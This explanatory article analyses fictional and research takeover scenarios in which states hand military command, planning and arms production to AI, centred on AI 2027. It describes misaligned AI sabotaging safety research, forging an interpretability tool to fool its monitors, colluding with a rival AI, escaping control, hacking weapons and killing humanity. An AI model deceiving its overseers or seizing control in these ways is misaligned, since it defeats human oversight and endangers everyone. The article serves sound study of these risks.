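# States handing military command and weapons production to AI in slow takeover scenarios

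## What would it mean for a state to hand military force to an AI?

A military handover to artificial intelligence is a state's decision to let AI systems direct its forces, plan its operations or run its weapons production. The idea comes mainly from writing about how advanced AI might end in catastrophe. In slow takeover scenarios, rival governments, each afraid of falling behind, put AI in charge of drone fleets, arms factories and war plans because it does the work faster and better than officers and managers do. The AI later turns those forces on the people who supplied them. In some other scenarios, the AI instead gets weapons by hacking into existing ones or inventing better ones.

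Such accounts raise two questions. The first is whether the handover decides how the scenario ends, or whether the AI would have won anyway. The second is whether real governments would take this step, given their current rules, weapons and factories. Answering either requires first defining "handing force to an AI", which can mean anything from using software that flags targets for an officer to letting a system run an army and the industry behind it.

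### Misaligned AI and slow takeover

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers and users intended. This can happen because developers train modern systems instead of programming them line by line, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways training can go wrong. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot.

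None of this requires consciousness, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls the belief that it does a common misconception. Misalignment is also different from incompetence, such as mistaking a bus for a tank. A misaligned system may identify the bus correctly but pursue a goal other than the intended one. An AI that faithfully carries out a brutal order is not misaligned in this sense either. The worry about power comes from a further argument, which the same paper reports, that more resources and a better chance of survival would help an AI achieve nearly any goal.

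In a slow takeover, AI takes months or years to gain control, through steps that people permit. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts an early takeover, in which a few systems rapidly invent technologies that outclass anything humans have, with a slower one, in which millions or billions of copies working across society gradually erode human control. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, starts from a world like the second. Before anything has gone wrong, AI already designs and runs factories, writes most code, would fight any war and does most of the checking on other AI. Christiano expects such a world even in the optimistic case, where the systems could take over together but don't try to. Dependence on AI therefore leads to catastrophe only if many systems are misaligned at the same time.

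*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms from AI weaken institutions until a shock causes a collapse. A slow takeover is easy to confuse with an accumulative catastrophe, but only the takeover requires an AI to end up in charge. A slow takeover may still end very quickly, because "slow" refers to the transfer of control.

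### Why physical force is an obstacle

AI software runs in data centres that people own, guard and supply with electricity. If an AI began visibly working against its owners, people could cut the power, arrest anyone helping it, refuse to carry out its instructions or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that humans would probably use their power to disable or correct a misaligned AI, which gives the AI a reason to take that power away from them. One side's gain in military power is also largely the other side's loss.

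In the essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first AI with human-level skills could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies coordinate against humanity. But they have no bodies, and if their hostility became obvious, people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers. The copies therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run computers and factories. They might get it by recruiting human allies with money, threats or promises, or by faking a company's records so that its servers appear to be doing their normal work. If AI already operates large numbers of drones and other military equipment,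 however, Karnofsky thinks defending some territory could be fairly straightforward, so a military handover would remove the copies' main obstacle in advance.

Other writers think the off switch is a weaker defence than it looks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that an AI could copy itself across the internet like a virus, persuade people to leave it plugged in, or gain bargaining leverage by breaking into critical systems. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that distributed backups or defensive measures could make shutdown technically impossible. People would also have to find an AI before they could bomb it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports an exercise in which participants played a US National Security Council committee facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping an international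 response.

These arguments better explain how an AI might survive than how it might win. A copy on a stolen server still depends on people to supply electricity and chips and to replace equipment that fails. Persuasion is the exception, because people who join the AI's side contribute their labor and weapons. The largest example would be a government willingly handing over its military forces.

### Command, planning and production

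The word "handover" covers three jobs that armed forces and ministries keep separate. Command is deciding on the use of force. Planning is proposing which targets to attack, in what order, and with which units. Production is designing and building the weapons.

A state could hand over weapons command, military planning or weapons production while keeping the others, and each would give a misaligned AI a different kind of power. An AI commanding a drone fleet could use force immediately, but only with the existing drones and only until the munitions ran out. A planning system would control no weapons, but it could influence a commander through the options it presented and those it left out. An AI in charge of production would take the longest to gain control of weapons, but its control might be the most thorough. Karnofsky mentions robots that leave the factory with hidden back doors, through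 which AI systems could later take them over.

In practice, the line between planning and command is blurring. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the decision to strike now depends less on the drone than on the software directing it, which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and will soon be able to determine what to hit and when without an operator. The paper calls for the US defence department to treat such software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. If the paper is right about where the decision is made, a state could hand over much of its military command while believing it had only bought a better planning tool.

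### A ladder of delegation

Within each job, a state can delegate a little or a lot. For the use of force, military writers usually describe the degree of delegation by the human's position relative to "the loop", the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding and striking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets, and nobody approves the attacks or can intervene in time. Delegation can be set out as a ladder of five rungs, with production added at the top.

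At the lowest level of delegation, AI advises. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is an example. CSIS describes it as software built for intelligence and targeting that gives its users a common intelligence picture. Officers look at that picture and decide for themselves what to do.

At the next level, AI plans and a human approves. For a single strike, the American company Anduril's Altius drone can find and track a target, but an operator must make the final call, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that interview and also describes the "agentic warfare" promoted by the company Scale AI, in which AI agents turn incoming data into proposed courses of action for commanders at every level. A human is still in the loop, as when AI only gives advice, but has less to do,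 because an officer can approve the proposed plan instead of working one out from a picture of the situation.

In the next arrangement, AI acts while a human can veto. The Aegis system on American warships and the land-based Patriot missile battery both have wartime modes in which, once a crew has switched them on, they fire at incoming threats that fit set parameters without further human action. These modes exist because a salvo of missiles may leave no time to approve each shot. Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped shape its policy, points out in the 2014 article *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* that operators may not know the system is malfunctioning until it has fired at the wrong thing, in which case they can only prevent further mistakes.

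A state can also let AI select and attack targets on its own. The Israeli Harpy is a one-way drone that its operator launches towards a general area. It circles, searches for enemy radars and dives into one that meets its criteria, and the operator doesn't know in advance which radar it will hit. Russia's V2U drone is a newer and less certain case. Ukrainian intelligence says it went into use in February 2025, and Just Security relays reports that it can use AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded a drone with this kind of full autonomy, but that Russia has come closest.

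On the top rung, AI also directs the factories. The clearest example is the fictional scenario AI 2027, in which the United States uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise very quickly and build robots. Terms like "human in the loop" fit this rung badly, because running a factory involves no decision to fire, and a person could approve every design without understanding any of them.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, notes that the United States and other countries have fielded weapons with autonomous functions for decades. The Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is near the top of the ladder, but nobody expects it to overthrow a government, because it only hunts radars. The takeover accounts require one general-purpose system, or many copies of it, to hold a high rung across many tasks at once.

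A weapon can move up or down the ladder without being modified. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but the drone can carry out the whole mission by itself, so its users are keeping it a rung below what it can do. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a description of a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator". A new order would be enough to move weapons like these up the ladder. A weapon's starting rung can also be debatable. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that a pilot fires at a distant aircraft and that then finds its own way to the target. Whether the pilot is in the loop depends on whether the loop ends with the launch or with the hit.

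### Formal authority and effective control

A general who gets all their information from one AI system still has, on paper, all the powers of a general. This is formal authority, the recognised right to decide. It differs from effective control, which is the ability to make a decision take effect and to change course afterwards.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) breaks the second idea into parts. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to reset those goals and needs a working cycle of sensing, decision and intervention. The system that carries out the goals must have enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and its parts must have goals close enough to the overall one. The general's formal authority covers setting the goals and making the decision in the middle of the cycle. If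 the AI does the sensing and intervening, the general depends on it both for knowledge of the battlefield before giving an order and for news of what happened to the order afterward.

People can depend on machines without losing control, though. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot decides entirely on information from sensors and computers, perhaps within seconds, yet Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful human control. They set three conditions for it: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful; and the weapon is designed and tested, and the operators trained, well enough for them to control it effectively.

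The general with the AI staff might appear to meet all three, but an AI can fail in a different way from a radar. A radar's faults do not depend on what the pilot is about to do with the picture, so trials on a test range are a fair guide to its behaviour in war. A misaligned AI could supply an accurate picture for years and stop once accuracy worked against its goals.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* imagines an AI deceiving the experts who supervise a fully automated economy, much as the Stuxnet computer worm gave Iranian technicians at the Natanz nuclear site false readings about their own equipment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a military version, in which a nuclear command system shows its overseers logs of secure authentications and confirmations from an ally while it is actually moving towards a launch. The paper calls this de facto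 delegation, because a person still has legal authority over the decision but no longer makes it. Both scenarios are thought experiments, but Stuxnet was real, and the technicians it misled had full authority over the machines it was attacking.

### Lending force and keeping it

A state that lets an AI use military force may or may not be able to take that power back, and only ordering the AI to stop would show which. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes under "loss of control" both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to restrain them. A military handover is a case of ceding control, and it becomes irreversible only if the AI actively resists or the transfer is so complete that the state no longer has the means to take its forces back.

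A state that runs an Aegis ship in automatic mode is still far from handing military force to an AI, because the crew is on board and can shut the system down. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) identifies what an AI would need to be given to bring a state closer: access to sensitive military data, the power to issue commands and the autonomy to pursue hidden objectives. It suggests that military pressure may make leaders more willing to grant these. Even then, an AI that commands human soldiers controls them only while they obey, and they can refuse once they learn that the orders no longer come from their government. Drones cannot refuse in this way, but they still need mechanics, armourers and munitions workers, and a fleet would soon run down without them.

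Production matters most because an AI with its own factories, and robots to staff them, could replace its losses and would no longer need the state's supplies. How much production it would need depends on how long it had to hold out. It would need a whole industry to fight for months, but an attack that succeeded within hours could rely only on weapons the state had put under its command, if the order to stand down came too late.

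## How does the handover happen in AI 2027?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a government that gives an AI control of its armed forces and never regains it. The AI Futures Project, a research group under the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month narrative of the coming years. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems that ends with Agent-5, and each does more of the work of building the next. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 early in 2027, which keeps DeepCent only months behind.

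By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. It is also misaligned. Its goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it cares about as much for people's preferences as most people do for those of insects. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In the race ending, executives, officials and generals hand over the country through a series of smaller decisions, without anyone ever deciding to hand it over. Most of these decisions look reasonable to someone who accepts the one before.

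### The vote to keep Agent-4

In AI 2027, the Pentagon starts buying more from OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though its bureaucracy and procurement process slow this down. In August 2027 the President wonders whether it is safe to connect OpenBrain's AI systems to military command networks. OpenBrain replies that it has tested them extensively and they are fully obedient.

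A month later, OpenBrain's safety researchers have doubts about Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests they had been using part of their ability to sabotage that research. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated work. The researchers write a memo, a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials.

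In October the researchers ask this committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The United States could pause without losing its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and both seem far-fetched. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and closer monitoring at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. According to the summary of AI 2027, the OpenBrain and senior Pentagon officials making the decision would lose a lot of power in a slowdown.

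The extra training removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 produces the evidence for its own trustworthiness, including a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. In November the committee is jubilant, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy in areas including weapons research and cyberattacks on China.

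At about the same time, China's General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. He fears that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their own case that AI is misaligned. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while the US is winning, and he agrees with them. By the time American generals hear about terrifying Chinese weapons, the President has already turned down China's offer of a pause.

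### From adviser to commander

In December 2027, powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. Almost all of them talk to it for hours a day. The few who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. Separate copies on secure computers handle classified material, but Agent-5 has built loopholes that let those copies pass secrets to the rest.

Nobody has yet given Agent-5 a weapon, and it does not try to take one. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, and they have nuclear weapons and far more physical power. It doesn't escape from OpenBrain's data centres either. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says that an escaped AI would fall behind the ones that stayed, because the leading companies own most of the advanced chips, and that people would unite against it if they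 noticed the escape. An AI that stays can gain influence over the company and then over the government.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this month was probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future, and Lifland also puts the point of no return at the end of 2027. Both dates fall before the army hands over anything, so it is debatable how much the handover itself affects the outcome.

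By mid-2028, Agent-5 is far better than the best humans in every field. It convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's AI to build new drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare for a nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can supply weapons to counter whatever China produces. AI 2027 describes the generals' decision in one sentence, saying that "top brass puts aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop". They speed up the deployment of Agent-5 in the armed forces and the arms industry.

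A footnote in AI 2027 lists some of what the generals are getting, including undersea drones that tail enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once, and small explosive drones that need no radio signal and that spies could smuggle close to bases and data centres. It also lists versions of Agent-5 for intelligence analysis, espionage, and command and control. The argument for the command version is that Agent-5 has proved to be the best strategist in the country in every wargame and simulation. The same AI takes over command, planning and production in the same few months.

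The Chinese AI is making the same argument to Chinese leaders. It is misaligned too, with somewhat different goals, and the two AIs have already agreed to support each other against the humans. The scenario leaves open whether Agent-5's warning is true when the generals first hear it. It soon becomes true, because each country's buildup confirms the other's fears.

Both governments then create special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations and AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to work there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of how to build each factory. The zones produce some weapons but mostly more factories, and by the end of 2028 they make a million robots a month.

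### The treaty and the killing

By 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, along with new nuclear missiles and new interceptors to stop them. The two governments agree to end the arms race. The treaty's central term, proposed by their AIs, is that a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both and will want both nations to flourish. International monitors watch as each side swaps its chips for ones that run the new system. The monitors can confirm that the old AIs are gone but not what the new one's goals are. It has inherited the goals of the two misaligned AIs, for which the treaty is a real compromise that avoids a fight between them.

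People keep their titles after that. Lifland says they are technically supposed to approve decisions but have little power, because the AIs are so much more capable. Everyone knows the AIs could overpower them, and trust grows with each week that they don't. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and needs the land where people live. Consensus-1 asks for permission to expand there and gets it with little trouble.

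In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread without symptoms, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones hunt down the survivors, such as sailors on submarines and people in bunkers.

The weapons that the generals approved in 2028 therefore do little of the killing. The factories matter more, because they let the AI carry on without human workers. Lifland says the AI waits two years mainly to make very sure that it can, though the authors don't feel strongly about the exact interval. Lifland also thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI in this position would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. That doubt is about what happens to people after the AI has won and doesn't affect the account of how it wins.

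### What the story depends on

The AI in this scenario is superhuman at almost everything, but *AI 2027* states in a box on persuasion that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, lobbying and strategy as a typical corporate lobbyist. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander recalls that the team debated whether to include superhuman persuasion at all, and he thinks leaving it out would change little. The reason, according to the summary of *AI 2027*, is that the humans wanted to deploy the AI widely anyway.

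This seems right about the generals' state of mind, but it covers only how Agent-5 persuades them. A typical lobbyist could not win every wargame, design weapons generations ahead of existing ones, or build a fake safety tool that passes every test. Without those abilities, Agent-5 would have much less to offer the generals.

The generals also depend on Agent-5 for information about the enemy. It reports the threat, devises the response and then carries it out. Nobody in the story checks its warning against satellite photographs or a human source in China. Checking might not have helped much, because China really is arming by then. An independent analyst could have confirmed the weapons but missed the more important agreement between the two AIs.

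Fear of the rival sways both governments because the race is so close. In the starkest version of this argument, Astral Codex Ten supposes that full automation would make an economy grow by 50% a year and half-hearted automation by 25%, so that holding back for more than about a year would be "slow-motion national suicide". At those rates, the faster-growing economy would be just over twice the size of the slower one after four years. A government that believed this could distrust its AI and still deploy it. With a lead of several years, the same government could afford to wait, so the plot depends heavily on the theft of Agent-2, which keeps the race close.

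Officials in the story can also cite a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028 based on a safety case concluding that it would always refuse malicious requests. According to a footnote, this conclusion is true, but it only addresses misuse by other people, and the danger comes from Agent-5's own goals. OpenBrain still uses older AIs to monitor Agent-5. However, Agent-3 and Agent-4 are more expensive to run than Agent-5, and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a dumber system. Most of the monitoring is therefore done by Agent-2, which is hopelessly outmatched.

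Finally, nothing goes badly wrong before 2030. Agent-5 mostly follows the rules and breaks them only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it. Earlier warnings about bioweapons and AI-driven market crashes have not come true, so people dismiss the new ones. The military fields a new kind of force within months, apparently without any accident bad enough to make the generals uneasy again.

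The way AI 2027 was written may partly explain that smooth record. Lifland points out that if a dramatic event has a 3% chance each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it. The figure is only an example, but at that rate there would be about a 60% chance of at least one such event in the thirty months from January 2028 to June 2030. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more of them. A superintelligent AI might make far fewer mistakes than the systems armies use now, but an accident could make a general hesitate even if the AI didn't cause it.

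### The other ending has a robot army too

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, brings in outside researchers, and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain's leaders enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The researchers then build a series of new systems, beginning with ones that reason in plain English so that people can read their reasoning. The series ends with Safer-4, a superintelligence that has the goals its developers intended.

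The military buildup happens anyway. In February 2028 an earlier model, Safer-3, tells the President he can hold back, race or make a deal with China, and he chooses to race. Both countries announce special economic zones. AI directs the factories, and workers follow its instructions for installing each piece of equipment. By May the Pentagon has first claim on the new robots. Most go to factories and construction sites, but many are drones and missiles. The public worries about a robot army, and the arms race pushes both governments to trust their AIs with more and more. AI 2027 is less explicit here about American commanders no longer making the decisions, but the pattern is the same, and it includes a treaty under which an AI called Consensus-1 replaces the existing AIs.

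The two endings differ mainly in the American AI's goals. An officer in mid-2028 would have trouble telling which ending was under way. In both, an AI that has passed its safety tests is designing weapons and running factories because China is doing the same. OpenBrain's researchers could not tell much better than the officer. AIs wrote most of the safety case and the tests for Safer-4, and if the researchers have made a mistake, they will learn of it too late. The slowdown makes the AI more likely to be trustworthy, but it leaves the state just as exposed if the AI is not.

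In this ending, the Chinese government still relies on a misaligned AI, DeepCent-2, for advice and has integrated it into its military. American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably faking its loyalty and offer to prove it if they can examine the system. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to use their own older models to run some tests designed by the American AI. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests took place, but the talks make no progress.

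DeepCent-2 then secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 it sabotages the Communist Party's attempts to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup aided by drones brings down the government. So even in the hopeful ending, China's government falls because it handed military power to a misaligned AI.

### How the authors built it and what they have revised

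The team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped it and started again several times. The scenario was informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments, companies or other actors and respond to one another's moves. This is a good way to test whether each decision seems natural to someone in that role, but it gives only weak evidence of how likely the whole sequence is. Lifland says that many of the details are individually improbable. For example, the team gave the particular goals it assigned to Agent-4 a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

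The scenario's five research supplements cover computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress after automation, AI goals and security, but none covers how armed forces adopt new systems. Astral Codex Ten mentions in a parenthesis that the national security state would have a chance to object, saying only that this "doesn't seem like the sort of thing they would do". The claim that generals would accept the handover is therefore one of the least supported in the scenario, even though two years of the story build on it.

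Most of the later revisions concern dates. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that could do essentially all human intellectual work, but their medians, the years by which they thought it as likely as not, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 at publication. In July 2025 the authors added a note that made their median for superhuman coding a year and a half later, and new modelling in December led to headlines about a delay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the authors objected that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which exaggerated the change.

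AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this point when it would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If that ratio held, the warning to the generals would come between late 2028 and late 2029 instead of in mid-2028. This estimate is crude because the scenario's later stages depend on AI speeding up its own development.

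*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, came out in July 2026 and is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor describes the proposal as a temporary pause in the most advanced research. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary offers something close to this in November 2027, and the President refuses.

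AI 2027 has a single dominant American company, but Lifland now thinks a close race between several is more likely. That would affect the handover, because the companies would be racing one another as well as China and could become more careless. But officials could also ask one company's AI about warnings from another's, and aligned AIs might help catch a misaligned one. Lifland is unsure how much this would help. The government might favour one company, or the companies' AIs might all be misaligned and cooperate if their goals were similar enough.

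## Do other takeover accounts need the handover, and does it decide the outcome?

In AI 2027, generals hand their forces to an AI because it warns them about the enemy and promises weapons to match whatever the enemy builds. Other takeover stories often include no such decision. In some, states automate their armies so gradually that nobody notices losing command. In others, the armed forces hardly appear, because AI-run companies have become too important to shut down or because the AI makes its own weapons. The handover therefore isn't necessary for every kind of takeover, but it could still decide the outcome in the stories that include it.

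### States that supply the force

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe that builds through the ordinary use of AI. Developers search for AI systems that perform well in training. Some of these systems may mainly seek influence, and training would not remove them, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. At first they are useful and appear harmless. Businesses, police forces, ministries and armies come to rely on them so heavily that people could not recover if many of them failed at once. Christiano thinks the collapse would probably start in a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, and the disruption would put others in situations unlike their training, causing more failures.

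Christiano gives armies only a short passage. As they become more automated, along with the police and the civil service, human control depends more and more on a complicated system. One day, he writes, "military leaders might issue an order and find it is ignored". They might panic and respond forcefully, but the response could run into the same problem. In this story, the generals lose command gradually, without anyone deciding to hand it over, and find out only when they try to use it.

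Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) gives the military a larger part. "Outer alignment" means giving an AI the right goal. The AI systems in this story pursue the goal they learned, but that goal is roughly to make sure that nothing people measure ever looks wrong. Defence contractors use AI to design drones, and the Pentagon uses AI to decide what to buy and how to deploy it. Everyone expects automated systems to manage the drones in a war, because people couldn't follow the fighting. American officials have no idea what such a war would look like, but their top priority is for the AI boom to go as fast in the United States as in China.

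People soon stop understanding the designs and judge them by results, such as whether American cities stay safe in wargames. In one game, the drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt its outgoing communications so that everything looks fine. Developers respond by checking satellites and other sensors, and by penalising any fraud discovered later. These fixes work for a long time, but the army becomes incomprehensible even to the people in charge of it, as automated systems buy weapons that automated contractors build. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. In the end, machines sabotage the sensors, seize data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

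This handover is about as complete as one could be, since it covers command, planning and production. But the state first loses its ability to understand what is happening. By the end, people can't tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another AI, so even an army under human command would not have known what to attack. Christiano says the story makes alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, and he doesn't offer it as a typical forecast.

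Takeovers like these need many AI systems to turn on people at about the same time. In his talk on misalignment, Christiano compares the problem to a revolt or a coup. All the systems behave as long as each expects the others to stop it, but all may rebel if each expects the others to join in. A war could cause that shift because it makes bad behaviour harder to notice and correct. A few early defections could also cause it if other systems took them as a sign that a takeover would work. Christiano adds that the easier it would be for AI systems to overpower people, the fewer defections it would take. Putting AI in charge of weapons makes overpowering people easier, so a handover could make the situation less stable even if every system involved had behaved perfectly so far.

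AI systems would not necessarily rebel together. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, one reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police one another. All the world's leaders could launch coups at once, the reader argued, but that doesn't make it likely. Another reader answered that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Those commanders already had troops, and a military handover would put AI systems in roughly the same position.

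Military automation can also end in catastrophe without a disloyal AI. In one scenario from the literature on catastrophic AI risk, officers give AI systems intelligence about an opponent and ask for the best plan. The systems reliably make better decisions than people, so officers give them more influence. Then a new technology makes surprise attacks faster and stealthier. Commanders fear they would have no time to respond, and reluctantly let AI control more of the retaliation. A system later mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back immediately. The other side's systems retaliate, and the war ends before anyone understands how it started.

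The handover matters in this scenario, because a person who had to approve the strike might have recognised the false alarm. The scenario is a good argument against automatic retaliation, but it provides little evidence about whether a misaligned AI would need an army to take over, because no AI ends up in charge.

### Control that erodes without a plot

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) barely mentions the army. Its scenario is "multipolar", meaning that there are several powerful actors, in this case companies. Software that automates management spreads through nearly every industry, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, until together they can operate without any outside company. Critch calls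 this network the "production web".

The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. Regulators can't keep track of them. Even their board members are unsure whether the companies serve humanity or only appease it. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

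In one version of the story, some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments can find no way to do it short of a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. So the state may still have an army but be unable to use it. Critch argues more broadly that competition would lead to the same result whoever took each step. Managers might lose their jobs before or after engineers, and banks might automate or lose their business to digital currencies. If this is right, keeping human generals would not be enough to keep control, because the army would still depend on an economy that people no longer ran. However, Critch doesn't explain who or what defends the facilities. If armed robots do, the companies have acquired a military force without any state handing one over.

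Even an AI that was loyal to its company's board might not warn the board about all this. Meetings take time, and a board worried about its competitors might tell the AI to stop checking in. A general in a very fast war might give the same instruction.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to culture and government as well as the economy. Governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this pressure would weaken as AI took over those roles. On this view, automating the army is one part of a wider loss of influence for citizens, and it matters even if the AI never disobeys an order, because a government that doesn't need its citizens to fight has one less reason to listen to them.

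### Force that the AI makes or takes

In other stories, the AI takes over without first being given an army. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, describes a misaligned AI that secretly runs copies of itself outside its developer's control. It provokes a war between the United States and China and releases biological weapons. The armed forces matter mainly because they are busy fighting each other. Armies have almost no role in the story told in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it and releases an engineered virus. People then need AI to develop treatments, and they need robots to replace the workers they have lost.

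In both stories, the AI can design a pathogen, get someone to make it, and keep its own computers running while society falls apart. These abilities make an army much less useful to it. An AI that lacked any of them would have more reason to want the protection of a state's armed forces.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes another way of acquiring force from scratch. The report is about people who use AI to seize power, so the AI in its examples works for someone. In one example, a company's AI automates the company's research and then physical work, and the company builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones to neutralise key military and government officials. The state never gave the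 company any military role. A misaligned AI in charge of the same factories could do this without the chief executive, and the civilian economy would have given it what the generals provide in AI 2027.

Hacking is an intermediate case, because the attacker doesn't need anyone's permission but the armed forces must already be using autonomous weapons. Forethought thinks that an attacker with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else could take control of some military AI systems and disable others, particularly if one developer's AI had designed most of them and they shared weaknesses. A state could therefore lose its automated forces to another AI even if the AI it had used to automate them was entirely trustworthy.

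### Soldiers who could refuse

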